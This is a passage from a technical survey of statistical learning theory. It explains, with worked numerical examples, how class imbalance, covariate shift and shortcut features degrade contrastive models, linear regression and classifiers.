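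More flexible models trained by contrastive learning can also neglect rare classes. In *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues (2026) let the model map inputs to any points within a unit ball. They consider one common class and several equally rare ones, and prove that, beyond a certain degree of imbalance, the map that minimises the expected loss sends every input from every rare class to the same point, making the rare classes impossible to tell apart. Their imbalance is between individual classes, not between types of class, and they do not study new classes at test time.

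Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse the training of a small transformer in *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data*. In their analysis, a neuron learns a feature with strength proportional to how often the feature occurs, relative to the most common one. The penalty on large weights in their loss may contribute to this, since penalties can themselves favour some features over others. Slavutsky and Benjamini's model has no such penalty, so its preference for the majority's features comes entirely from the mixture.

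### What happens when the mixture flips

Suppose that the majority type makes up only 10% of the classes at test. The weights do not change, and neither does the distribution of distances for any given combination of types. What changes is how common each combination is:

| Types of the two classes | Share of different-class pairs in training | Share at test | Mean distance | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
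| Both majority | 81% | 1% | 0.785 | 0.123 |
| One of each | 18% | 18% | 0.643 | 0.171 |
| Both minority | 1% | 81% | 0.501 | 0.273 |

Two different classes of the minority type are, on average, only 0.501 apart, half the target distance. This hardly mattered in training because such pairs contributed about 2% of the loss from different-class pairs, but at test they contribute 87% of it.

Both inputs in a same-class pair have the same centre, so the type does not affect the difference between them. The mean distance for these pairs stays at 0.316 and their mean loss at 0.110. But the mean distance for different-class pairs falls from 0.757 to 0.529, so its ratio to the same-class distance drops from 2.40 to 1.68. The two sets of distances therefore overlap more, which makes same-class and different-class pairs harder to tell apart.

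The expected loss rises from 0.122 to 0.182 because the weights were chosen for a different mixture. The new population is no harder, since the majority and minority groups have the same number of features and exchanging their weights would bring the loss back to exactly 0.122.

The damage grows gradually with the size of the shift. If the types were equally common at test time, the same weights would have a loss of 0.147, while the best weights for that population would have a loss of 0.129.

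### Why more data from the same mixture does not help

The weights depend only on expected values over the training population, which the averages over training pairs approach as the sample grows. Unlimited data would therefore give exactly the weights in the example, as long as the majority share stayed at 90%. A larger sample would contain more minority-type classes, but their share, and so their influence on the average loss, would not change.

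Least squares does not have this problem when the linear form is correct, because the true weights are best for every distribution of the inputs. In the matching model, no single set of weights is best for every mixture. Each type of pair, majority or minority, favours weight on its own features, and ρ determines how much each type counts.

With ρ = 0.5, the two groups have the same average V_g, 4.1, and the equations treat them identically. Each majority or minority feature then gets a squared weight of 0.0072, and each shared feature gets 0.0075. Using these weights under the other mixtures shows how much the preference for the majority features is worth:

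| Weights | Loss when 90% of classes are majority type | Loss when 10% are |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the 90% mixture | 0.122 | 0.182 |
| Best for an even mixture | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| Shared features only, best weight | 0.214 | 0.214 |

The even-mixture weights increase the training loss by only 0.008 but reduce the loss after the flip by 0.052. With these weights, the mean different-class distance is 2.04 times the mean same-class distance under any mixture, because a pair gains on one group of features whatever it loses on the other. ERM on the 90% mixture still does not select these weights, because it minimises only the training loss.

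Slavutsky and Benjamini conclude from the model that a robust representation should prioritise the shared features, because these separate both types of class. However, a distance based only on the shared features (last row) is completely stable but has a higher loss in this example than the ERM weights, even after the flip. Its ratio of mean distances is better (2.0, against 1.68 for the ERM weights), but with only five features, the distance of an individual pair varies too much around its mean. The type-specific features are also useful at test, as long as the model does not depend on one group of them at the expense of the other.

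## How much does regression error grow when test variance moves to other features?

In regression with one correct linear rule, unlike in the matching model, all of the excess error after a covariate shift comes from differences between the fitted and true weights. A fitted weight can be wrong because a penalty, early stopping or a shortage of examples shrinks it towards zero, or because label noise pushes it up or down at random. Statisticians call the resulting errors bias and variance, but "shrinkage error" and "noise error" are clearer here because "variance" already refers to the features.

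In the two-feature demand model, temperature has variance 4 and humidity 0.01 in the inland region, and these variances swap on the coast. Shrinking the humidity weight to zero adds 4 to the error on the coast, however many inland examples there are. Least squares doesn't shrink the weights, but label noise still makes them inaccurate. With noise of variance 1 and 100 inland examples, the humidity weight is typically off by about 1 and the temperature weight by only 0.05, because temperature varied far more in training. The expected excess error is 0.02 inland and 4.1 on the coast, where ignoring humidity would be slightly better. With 10,000 examples, the coastal error drops to 0.04.

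### The average variance ratio

Suppose there are p uncorrelated Gaussian features, n training examples with n > p + 1, and label noise of variance σ². The random error in the least-squares weight of feature i then has variance

σ² / [(n − p − 1) λᵢ].

Multiplying this by the test variance λ̃ᵢ gives the feature's contribution to the excess test error. The sum over all features is

excess test error = σ² × p/(n − p − 1) × (average of λ̃ᵢ/λᵢ).

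Tripuraneni and colleagues start their theory of covariate shift from this formula. Without a shift, every variance ratio is 1, so the shift multiplies the error by the average ratio. In the demand model the two ratios are 0.0025 and 400, so the error grows by a factor of about 200.

In training, a feature that hardly varies contributes as much error as one that varies a lot, because its estimated weight is noisier but its variance is smaller by the same factor. The true weights do not appear in the formula, so a feature unrelated to the label adds as much error as any other when its variance rises. The formula also holds when the test covariance matrix is not diagonal in the principal axes of the training data, with λ̃ᵢ as the test variance along the i-th axis.

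In general, no fitting method can remove this extra error. For linear regression, Ge and colleagues proved that every method has a worst-case error of at least a constant times the same sum of variance ratios, divided by n. Ridge regression can reduce the noise error, but it adds some shrinkage error.

The factor p/(n − p − 1) depends on the size of the training set. With 50 features, it is 0.11 for 500 examples and 5.6 for 60, and the shift multiplies it. These values are averages over possible training sets, and the error from a particular training set can be much larger. *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile* (2026) traces the worst cases to directions in which the sample varies very little. The error of unpenalised regression depends on 1/u, where u is the sample variance in such a direction, and 1/u has no upper limit. A ridge penalty keeps the corresponding term bounded. *Pooling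 Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift* notes in its review of earlier work that even a small penalty smooths away the peak in average error where n is close to p.

### Easy and hard shifts

Tripuraneni and colleagues illustrate the formula with a family of two-group distributions. In the distribution introduced earlier, a third of the features have training variance 2 and the rest have ½. A parameter θ sets the shift. Each feature's test variance is its training variance raised to the power θ, rescaled so that the average test variance stays at 1.

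| θ | Test variances (first group, second group) | Variance ratios | Average variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8/3, 1/6 | 4/3, 1/3 | 0.67 |
| 1 (no shift) | 2, 1/2 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 2 | 1.5 |
| −1 | 1/3, 4/3 | 1/6, 8/3 | 1.83 |

At θ = 2, the test data vary even more along the features that varied most in training, and the noise error falls by a third. At θ = −1, it rises by 83%. The direction matters because moving one unit of test variance from a feature with training variance 2 to one with training variance ½ lowers the first feature's ratio of test to training variance by ½ but raises the second's by 2.

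These changes are modest because the training variances differ only by a factor of 4, which keeps the multiplier between 0.5 and 2 for any θ. If the variances differed by a factor of 100, with one feature in eleven at 10 and the others at 0.1, θ = −1 would multiply the error by 10.

The family is a special case of a general ordering. Tripuraneni and colleagues call a shift easy if the ratio of test to training variance never falls as the training variance rises, and the total test variance is no larger than the total training variance. A shift is hard if the ratio never rises with the training variance and the total test variance is no smaller. The noise error of least squares cannot increase under an easy shift or decrease under a hard one. Of two shifts from the same training distribution, the first is easier if the ratio of its test variance to the second's never falls as the training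 variance rises, and its total test variance is no larger than the second's.

Many shifts are neither easy nor hard. For example, three features might have training variances of 4, 1 and ¼, and test variances of 2, 3 and ¼. The total variance is unchanged, but the ratios of test to training variance are 0.5, 3 and 1, which rise and then fall as training variance decreases. The ordering therefore does not classify this shift, although the formula still gives a multiplier of 1.5.

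The ordering also applies where the simple formula does not. Tripuraneni and colleagues proved a version of it for random feature regression, which fits a linear model to fixed, random, nonlinear functions of the inputs. If the overall scale of the inputs stays the same, a harder shift never reduces the bias, and it never reduces the total error as long as the label noise is below a threshold that depends on the nonlinear function.

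When the scale of the test variances changes, a lower error doesn't necessarily mean a better model. Halving every test variance halves a linear model's excess error, but it also halves the variance of the signal w*·x, so the model misses the same share of the signal as before.

### When the model fits the noise exactly

The formula no longer applies when there are more features than examples. The minimum-norm interpolator then fits the noise in the training labels along with the signal. This can be nearly harmless, in which case it is called benign overfitting. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) reports that earlier work found it when a fairly small set of directions contains most of the signal and a great many other directions have similar variance.

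Mallinar and colleagues asked how a covariate shift changes the error in this situation. Their approximation uses the following quantities:

- k is the number of leading features, which have large training variances.
- α is the factor by which the shift multiplies the variance of every leading feature. It is not the ridge penalty, for which the earlier formulas used the same letter.
- β is the factor by which the shift multiplies the variance of the other p − k features.
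- R_k is the effective rank of those other features, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², with both sums over the features after the first k.

Up to constant factors, the noise error is then

σ² × (α × k/n + β × n/R_k).

The first term is the error that least squares on the k leading features would give with plenty of data. The second comes from the small-variance features, which the interpolator uses to fit the noise. Let S be their total training variance. When there are very many of these features, the training inputs are nearly orthogonal along them, each with squared length about S. To fit a noise value ε on one example, the interpolator adds about ε/S times that example's input to the weights. Over n examples, this gives the weight of feature i a random error with variance nλᵢσ²/S². Multiplying by the test variance βλᵢ and summing over the small-variance features gives βσ² × nΣλᵢ²/S², which is βσ²n/R_k.

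The effective rank measures both how many small-variance features there are and how even their variances are. A thousand features with equal variance have an effective rank of 1,000. If one of them has 100 times the variance of the others, the effective rank drops to about 110, because much of the fitted noise goes into that one feature. When the effective rank is high, the noise is spread over so many features that little of it affects any new prediction.

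*A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (2026) finds that changing the covariance matrix in only k directions, however large the change, alters the noise error by at most 3kσ²/n. But two covariance matrices can be close in every direction and still produce different noise errors. In one example, the noise error tends to zero for the first matrix and to 0.17σ² for the second.

Mallinar and colleagues call a shift beneficial if it lowers the excess error and malignant if it raises it. They concentrate on the noise error because, in their experiments, the shrinkage error was negligible when overfitting was benign. If α and β are both below 1, the shift is beneficial, and if both are above 1, it is malignant. When they point in opposite directions, the change in error is proportional to

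(α − 1) × k/n + (β − 1) × n/R_k.

When the effective rank is low, the second term is larger and β determines the outcome. As the effective rank grows, that term shrinks and α determines it instead. Adding more small-variance features does not change the first term.

To test this, they simulated 60 training examples with 10 leading features of variance 1 and a varying number of features of variance 0.000001. The shift doubled the leading variances and cut the others to a tenth, so α = 2 and β = 0.1. Averaged over 100 runs, the effect of the shift changed direction twice as they added features, once when there were fewer features than examples and once when there were more. The two formulas put the changes at about 21 and 334 features:

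| Number of features | Noise error without shift (÷ σ²) | Noise error after shift (÷ σ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 21 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| 110 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| 334 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 6,010 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

The first three rows use the exact least-squares formula. The last three ignore the constant factors in the approximation, so the figure of 334 is rough. With 50 features, 40 of the 50 variance ratios are 0.1, and the least-squares error depends equally on every ratio, however small the feature's variance. With 6,010 features, the small-variance features contribute very little error, so doubling the variance of the 10 leading features nearly doubles the total error.

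### Moving variance to the small features

It would be a mistake to conclude that a model with thousands of small-variance features is safe when test variance moves to them. The value of β in the simulation was 0.1, and a real transfer of variance can make it enormous. Take the last row of the table and move half of the leading features' variance, 5 units in total, evenly onto the 6,000 small-variance features. Each of those now has about 834 times its training variance. The noise error becomes

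0.5 × 10/60 + 834 × 60/6,000 = 8.4

in units of σ², or 48 times its value without the shift. Mallinar and colleagues state the general condition: for the second term to vanish, β must be small compared with R_k/n, which is only 100 here.

The shrinkage error also grows. The interpolator shrinks the weights of the small-variance features almost to zero, so each adds roughly λ̃ᵢwᵢ*² to the test error. A higher effective rank reduces the error from noise but does not recover these weights.

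Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, dropped the assumption that both covariance matrices are diagonal in the same axes and allowed a ridge penalty. They proved that the test error falls as fast with n as it would without a shift if the variance ratios along the leading directions stay bounded and the overall size of the variance in the other directions is not much larger in testing than in training.

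The noise error hardly depends on how the test variance is spread among the small-variance directions. In the example above, putting all 5 units on a single small-variance feature would give the same expected noise error as spreading them over 6,000. The variance needs to be even across these directions only in training, where evenness keeps the fitted noise spread thinly over many of them. Tang and colleagues explain that when there are enough small-variance directions in training, almost any test input is nearly orthogonal to the training inputs.

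They also constructed a case where the second condition fails and no ridge penalty works well. A simple version has 10,000 examples with noise variance 1, one leading feature with variance 1 and true weight 1, and 100 features with training variance 0.01 and true weight 0. At test, every feature has variance 1. Without a penalty, the excess error is about 1.0, nearly all of it from features that have no effect on the label. A larger penalty shrinks their noisy weights but also the useful one. The best penalty is 0.1, where these two sources of error are equal and total 0.017. Least squares on the leading feature alone would have an excess error of 0.0001.

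In this construction, the number of small features grows like √n and their training variance falls like 1/√n. With a million examples there are 1,000, each with variance 0.001. A hundredfold increase in data reduces the best ridge error only to 0.0019, about a ninth of its former value. Tang and colleagues proved that no penalty makes the error fall faster than 1/√n here. If the number of small features and their variance stayed fixed as the data grew, the error would eventually fall like 1/n.

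Principal component regression, which fits least squares only to the directions in which the training inputs vary most, achieves the 1/n rate in this construction. It succeeds because the small features it drops have true weights of zero. If those features mattered, it would fail in the same way as the demand model that ignores humidity.

### One dominant direction

Shrinkage error can be large even without a shift. Li and Sonthalia (2026), in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, studied the minimum-norm interpolator on data where one direction, the spike, has variance 1 + γ and all others have variance 1. Let c be the number of features per training example. If the true weights have length 1 and point along the spike, and the labels contain no noise, their formula for the excess error reduces to

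(1 − 1/c) × c²(1 + γ)/(γ + c)².

With 100 features per example, this gives:

| γ | Variance of the signal | Excess error | Share of the signal missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | 97% |
| 100 | 101 | 25 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 0.97 | 0.01% |

As the spike gets stronger, the error first grows and then shrinks. The other features act like a ridge penalty of about c, so the spike keeps only about half of its true weight when γ = c, even though its variance is already large. Li and Sonthalia proved that the error grows without limit if c and γ both go to infinity and γ grows more slowly than c². They call this catastrophic overfitting. The term describes the size of the error, but the share of the signal that the model misses keeps shrinking, as the last column shows.

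Test error can be much larger when a covariate shift strengthens the spike after training. If the spike had strength γ = 1 in training and γ = 100 at test, the fitted weight along it would be about 0.02 and the test error about 97, compared with 25 for a model trained with γ = 100.

Li and Sonthalia also analyse a shift in which the label's dependence on the spike changes between training and test. They call this covariate shift, but it is a concept shift. The resulting error is the square of that change times the spike's variance, so it grows without limit as the spike gets stronger.

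### One training set, several populations

A model trained on a mixture of populations faces a covariate shift whenever someone applies it to just one of them. Suppose the minority supplies 10% of the examples, both populations follow the same linear rule, and half of the features have the same variance in both. The other half vary only in the minority. Their variance in the pooled training data is then a tenth of their variance in the minority, so their variance ratio is 10 for minority inputs and 0 for majority inputs. With plenty of data, least squares has an average variance ratio of

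½ × 1 + ½ × 10 = 5.5

for the minority and 0.5 for the majority. The noise error is 11 times as large for the minority, although the two populations have the same true weights and the same label noise. Averaged over the whole mixture, the multiplier is exactly 1, so the overall test error gives no sign of the problem.

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, derived ridge regression's error on each population when the numbers of features and examples are both large. They varied the model's size by first compressing the inputs into a chosen number of random combinations. In one set of simulations, half of the features had variance 2 in both populations, and the rest had variance 0.2 in the minority and zero in the majority.

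The minority's error peaked at model sizes that depended on the number of features per example, and the peaks became steeper when the minority-only features varied more. In the least-squares calculation above, the variance of these features cancels out because it raises the training and test variances by the same factor. Compression prevents exact cancellation because a small model cannot give every feature its own weight. In some settings, the minority's error levelled off above the majority's however large the model became.

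### Why some large shifts cost little

General theory often overstates how much covariate shift harms ERM. A standard bound multiplies the training risk by the largest ratio of test density to training density over all inputs. If the variance of a Gaussian feature rises even slightly, this largest ratio is infinite, because the density ratio grows without limit at extreme values. The bound is then useless, even though the average variance ratio barely changes.

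Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, found a tighter bound for shifts that affect some features much more than others. They assume that the label is the sum of a simple function of some features, a complex function of others, and noise. A function is simple here if it comes from a small set of candidates, for example one with few adjustable weights. They proved that ERM learns the simple function more accurately than the complex one, except for errors that the complex function can offset. A large shift in the simple function's features therefore multiplies only a small error.

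Suppose the largest density ratio is 100 for all features together but only 2 for the complex ones. Let the excess training risk be 0.01, of which the simple function accounts for 0.0001. (The numbers are invented.) The standard bound on the test error is 100 × 0.01 = 1. The bound from Simchowitz and colleagues is

2 × (100 × 0.0001 + 2 × 0.01) = 0.06.

When the simple function is linear, a bound on variance ratios can replace its density ratio. The variances are those of the simple features after subtracting what the complex features predict about them. This bound can be finite even where the density ratio is infinite.

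Their result requires a correctly specified model, and it does not remove the error caused by shifts in the complex features. The least-squares formula gives a similar pattern. If 5 of 505 features have a variance ratio of 20 and the other 500 have a ratio of 1, the average ratio is 1.19, so the noise error rises by only 19%. If instead the 500 features have a ratio of 20 and the 5 have a ratio of 1, the noise error rises almost twentyfold.

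## Why do classifiers rely on features that stop predicting the label?

In the regression examples, each feature kept the same relationship to the label, and the error grew because features with inaccurate weights began to vary more. A shortcut feature, by contrast, stops predicting the label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, give the example of telling cows from camels when most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand. A classifier that relies on the background will fail on a cow in a desert, even if grass and sand are as common in the test photographs as in training.

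Training variance still helps determine which of several predictive features a fitted model uses. How much this harms the model's accuracy depends on whether those features continue to predict the label.

### Shortcuts that improve training predictions

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1. A reliable feature equals y plus noise of variance 0.5. A shortcut feature is also +1 or −1, and equals y in 90% of training examples. With unlimited data, least squares gives the reliable feature a weight of 0.42 and the shortcut 0.47. The mean squared error is 0.21, compared with 0.33 for the best model that uses only the reliable feature. If the shortcut equals y in only 10% of test examples, both features keep the same variance, but the two-feature model's error rises to 1.07, slightly worse than always predicting zero. The error of the model that uses only the reliable feature stays at 0.33.

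As in the earlier least-squares examples, the shortcut's variance does not affect the predictions here unless training penalises large weights.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied ridge regression where the label depends only on the reliable features and the shortcut is correlated with them. The fitted model's reliance on the shortcut is zero on average without a penalty, but with one, their upper bound on this reliance rises with the shortcut's largest variance in any direction.

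In a two-feature version, let the label equal a reliable feature of variance 1, let the shortcut have a correlation of 0.8 with that feature, and set the penalty to 0.5. If the shortcut has variance 0.1, raising it by one standard deviation changes the prediction by 0.05, while raising the reliable feature by one standard deviation changes it by 0.64. If the shortcut has variance 10, the changes are 0.43 for the shortcut and 0.44 for the reliable feature. The penalty discourages putting the full weight on the reliable feature, and a high-variance shortcut can replace part of that weight with a small weight of its own.

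Bombari and Mondelli also tested this on photographs of boats and trucks. When they evened out the variance of the backgrounds across directions before fitting a linear model, the model relied less on the background. The usual way of tuning the penalty, which is to minimise error on the training distribution, does not solve the problem. They proved that, with enough data and uncorrelated reliable features of equal variance, the penalty chosen this way lies in a range where increasing it makes the model rely more on the shortcut.

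### When the reliable feature is enough

Classifiers also rely on shortcuts they don't need. An animal's shape is enough to tell whether it is a cow, whatever the background. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that the shift in such tasks is technically a covariate shift, because the relation between the whole input and the label never changes. Only the relation between the background alone and the label changes.

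Nagarajan and colleagues asked why a linear classifier would use the background in this case. A linear classifier predicts the sign of w·x, and the margin of an example is y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. The usual loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), which falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero. If some weights classify every training example correctly, doubling them lowers the loss further. The weights therefore grow without limit under gradient descent, while their direction converges.

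That is the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, the smallest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Like the minimum-norm interpolator, this classifier depends on the scale of the features.

To rule out more obvious causes of failure, Nagarajan and colleagues considered only easy tasks, in which the reliable features determine the label and have the same distribution in training and test. The shortcut takes two values in training, is a separate coordinate of the input, and is independent of the reliable features given the label. In the simplest such task, the reliable feature equals the label y and the shortcut is +B or −B. The maximum-margin classifier then ignores the shortcut, however often it agrees with the label. Two properties of less simple data cause the classifier to use the shortcut.

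### Geometric skew

A training example is agreeing if the shortcut predicts its true label and conflicting if the shortcut predicts the other label. Examples in real data vary in difficulty, and conflicting examples are rarer, so they are less likely to include very hard ones.

Suppose the strength of the reliable feature is spread evenly between 1 and 9, and the shortcut has size 2. With 99 agreeing examples and one conflicting example, the weakest agreeing example has a strength of about 1, while the conflicting one has an average strength of 5. Take these as the two hardest cases, with inputs y·(1, 2) and y·(5, −2). The margin conditions are

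w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 1 and 5w₁ − 2w₂ ≥ 1.

The smallest solution that uses only the reliable feature is (1, 0), with length 1, but the smallest solution overall is (⅓, ⅓), with length 0.47. The shortcut supplies most of the margin on the weak agreeing example, and in the conflicting example the reliable feature is strong enough to outweigh a shortcut that points the wrong way. At test, a weak example with a conflicting shortcut, y·(1, −2), has a margin of ⅓ − ⅔ = −⅓, so the classifier gets it wrong.

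The size of the shortcut affects the result, as the same calculation with other sizes shows:

| Size of shortcut | Training variance of shortcut | Weights (reliable, shortcut) | Margin on a weak conflicting example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | (0.80, 0.40) | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | (0.33, 0.33) | −0.33 |
| 10 | 100 | (0.33, 0.07) | −0.33 |

When the shortcut varies little, it would need a large weight to be useful, so the classifier relies mostly on the reliable feature. When the shortcut is larger, it contributes twice as much as the reliable feature to the margin of a weak example. Its weight in the last row is small only because its values are large.

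In this example, more data would nearly remove the problem. With 900 agreeing and 100 conflicting examples, the weakest conflicting example would typically have a strength of about 1.08, and the weight on a shortcut of size 2 would fall to about 0.02. But when Nagarajan and colleagues fitted maximum-margin classifiers to random nonlinear features of images of handwritten digits, the weight vector kept getting longer as they added examples. Using the reliable features to fit only the few conflicting examples therefore takes a much shorter weight vector than using them to fit the whole training set. They call this gap geometric skew.

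Let r be the length of the weight vector needed to classify the conflicting examples, where the shortcut disagrees with the label, divided by the length needed to classify all the examples. Both lengths are measured using only the reliable features. For a shortcut of size 1, they proved that the shortcut's weight lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. The weight is therefore at least 0.8 when r = 0.01, and it cannot be positive when r = 1.

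They argue that the same geometry explains some failures of neural networks. In one experiment, most training photographs of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a minority had a green one, and tint was uncorrelated with the label. When they tinted every test photograph green, the network's accuracy fell by at least about 20%.

### Statistical skew

Even where the maximum-margin classifier ignores the shortcut, gradient descent may take extremely long to get there. Return to the task in which the reliable feature equals y, and give the shortcut size 1. Let p be the share of agreeing examples. With the exponential loss, e^(−margin), and very small steps from zero, one can solve for the margins after training time t:

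agreeing examples: w₁ + w₂ = ln(1 + 2pt)

conflicting examples: w₁ − w₂ = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

The shortcut's weight w₂ is half the difference between these, and it approaches ½ ln(p/(1 − p)) instead of zero. The reliable feature's weight w₁ is half their sum, and it grows only with the logarithm of t. For p = 0.9:

| Training time | Reliable weight | Shortcut weight | Shortcut ÷ reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
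| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 8.70 | 1.10 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

Early in training, all examples have similar losses, so they contribute about equally to each gradient step. The shortcut agrees with the label in most of them, so its weight increases. Later steps could correct this, but by then the classifier fits every example and the gradients are tiny. Nagarajan and colleagues call this statistical skew. They proved that in any easy task without geometric skew, the shortcut's relative contribution shrinks only like 1/ln t, where t is training time. It shrinks more slowly when the shortcut agrees with the label more often.

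In this example the reliable feature always has the larger weight, so reversing the shortcut at test causes errors only if the shortcut also becomes larger. After a training time of 100, a conflicting shortcut changes the prediction once it reaches 3.8 times its training size. After 1,000,000, it has to reach 12 times.

To isolate the effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every training image, one with a shortcut that agreed with the label and one with a shortcut that conflicted with it. They duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. Duplicating examples does not change the maximum-margin solution, so any added reliance on the shortcut had to come from the training process. The networks trained on the duplicated data were less accurate when the shortcut's size and correlation changed.

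Their upper bounds also show that linear classifiers do not fail on these easy tasks when neither skew is present. On harder tasks, classifiers can fail for other reasons, such as noise in the reliable feature.

### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is the probability that its sign matches the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it.

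The experiment used inputs with 100 dimensions, generated from two underlying features, a reliable one and a shortcut. The distance between a feature's class averages determined its predictivity. The experiment varied availability through amplification and nesting. Amplification multiplies a feature by a constant, which changes its variance in training, so a feature made 64 times as large has 4,096 times the variance. Nesting passes a feature through layers of a random nonlinear network, which makes it harder to recover.

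To measure how much each trained model relied on the shortcut, the researchers ran it on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features. They compared how closely its outputs followed the sign of the shortcut with how closely they followed the sign of the reliable feature. Even the best possible classifier made some use of the shortcut because the two features were correlated, so the researchers subtracted that classifier's score from the model's and called the difference shortcut bias.

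When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the more available one. When that feature was amplified enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. This bias grew with the network's depth. Linear models showed little of it, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

The team then drew each feature as a coloured shape and trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, on the pictures. Making the shortcut's shape larger increased the bias. In photographs of birds, shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network more accurate on birds whose background was typical of the wrong label.

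The result for linear models is consistent with the analysis of geometric skew because the data were different. In the linear-model experiment, the two classes overlapped, so no weights could classify every example correctly and the logistic loss had a minimum at finite weights. With 3,200 examples and only two underlying features, the data determined that minimum well, and rescaling a feature does not change the predictions at that minimum. Linear models can therefore still rely on shortcuts on other data.

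Hermann and colleagues also proved that a very wide two-layer linear network is equally sensitive to both features, however much each is amplified. They also showed that the same network with ReLU activations is biased towards the more available feature when both are equally predictive. The proof assumes that examples of the same class lie close together, and it approximates the ReLU network. The two sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative, so the theorem is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size in practice.

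A nonlinear network can also neglect a reliable feature because that feature is harder to compute. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), the true label depends on whether two binary inputs differ, and a separate linear feature correlates with the label. During training, the linear shortcut competes with the true rule and eventually suppresses it.

### Is the maximum margin to blame?

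Puli and colleagues attribute classifiers' reliance on shortcuts they don't need mainly to the maximum-margin solution. They trained a linear classifier with 300 features on 1,000 examples. One feature equalled the label. Another, ten times as large, agreed with the label in 90% of training examples and 10% of test examples. The other 298 were noise. The classifier reached 100% accuracy in training but less than 40% at test, even though it had fewer weights than training examples.

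A small weight on the shortcut was enough to give the agreeing examples a large margin. The classifier then used the noise features to fit the hundred or so conflicting examples individually. At test, it was about 90% accurate on agreeing examples and about 30% on conflicting ones, where the memorised noise did not help. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes a more general version of this sequence, in which the loss on most examples flattens out once the shortcut fits them, leaving little gradient to increase the weight on the reliable feature.

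Puli and colleagues proved that if every example must have the same margin, and there are more examples than features, the only solution in this task uses the reliable feature alone. Least squares would find this solution, because its loss is zero only when every margin equals 1. They therefore proposed losses that rise again when a margin becomes too large, a method known as margin control.

Their proof needs a reliable feature without noise. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) drops both that condition and Hermann and colleagues' assumption that examples lie close together. The NTK, or neural tangent kernel, measures how much a small training step on one example changes the network's output for another. Its eigenfunctions are output patterns that the network learns independently of one another, and the network learns those with larger eigenvalues faster.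 For a linear network, the kernel is proportional to the dot product of the two inputs. If the inputs average zero, its eigenvalues are therefore proportional to the variances along the data's principal axes.

Lim and colleagues model the data as clusters, where most examples belong to clusters that share the shortcut. Suppose 90% of examples are scattered around y·(1, 0) and 10% around y·(0, 1), with variance 0.5 in every direction within each cluster. The first feature has an eigenvalue of 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, and the second has 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. Fitted with the squared loss, their weights are

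0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64 and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17.

This is the ridge formula with the within-cluster variance in place of the penalty. As that variance goes to zero, both weights approach 1. But unlike a well-chosen penalty, the variance does not shrink as the training set grows, so the imbalance remains even with unlimited data.

These weights classify 91% of the common cluster correctly but only 64% of the rare one. Equal weights would give 84% on both. ERM on this mixture selects the unequal weights, which have an overall accuracy of 89%. If the cluster shares were reversed at test time, that accuracy would fall to 67%.

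Margin control, such as a penalty on the squared output, does not correct this imbalance. With the squared loss, the penalty shrinks every weight by the same factor, so every prediction keeps its sign. With the logistic loss, a strong penalty keeps outputs close to zero, where the loss is nearly linear in the margin. Minimising a linear loss plus the squared penalty gives weights in the same proportions as least squares. Lim and colleagues conclude that the maximum margin is not the only major cause of shortcut learning.

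The two explanations are compatible. Puli and colleagues show that margins can make a classifier rely on a shortcut that the best predictor does not use. Lim and colleagues show that noise can make even the best linear predictor depend on the shortcut. Since photographs of the same kind of object differ a great deal, controlling the margin will probably remove only part of the reliance on shortcuts.

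Lim and colleagues also found signs of this pattern in ResNet-18. On two photograph datasets, labels based on shortcuts matched the kernel's leading eigenfunctions better than the true labels did. This evidence is weaker because they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions.

In Colored-MNIST, a common test dataset, the shortcut (colour) can vary much more than the reliable feature (digit shape). The dataset contains handwritten digits in two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, with colours that match the class in most cases. For a version with a 90% match, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, attribute 25.43% of the pixel variance to colour and 16.61% to digit class. The second figure greatly overstates the contribution of the digits' shapes because it also includes variance from colour. Since 90% of one class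 is red and 90% of the other is green, the class averages differ by 0.8 times the full colour difference. Colour alone would therefore give digit class a share of 0.8² × 25.43%, or 16.3%, which leaves very little for the difference in average shape between the classes.

### When more data makes things worse

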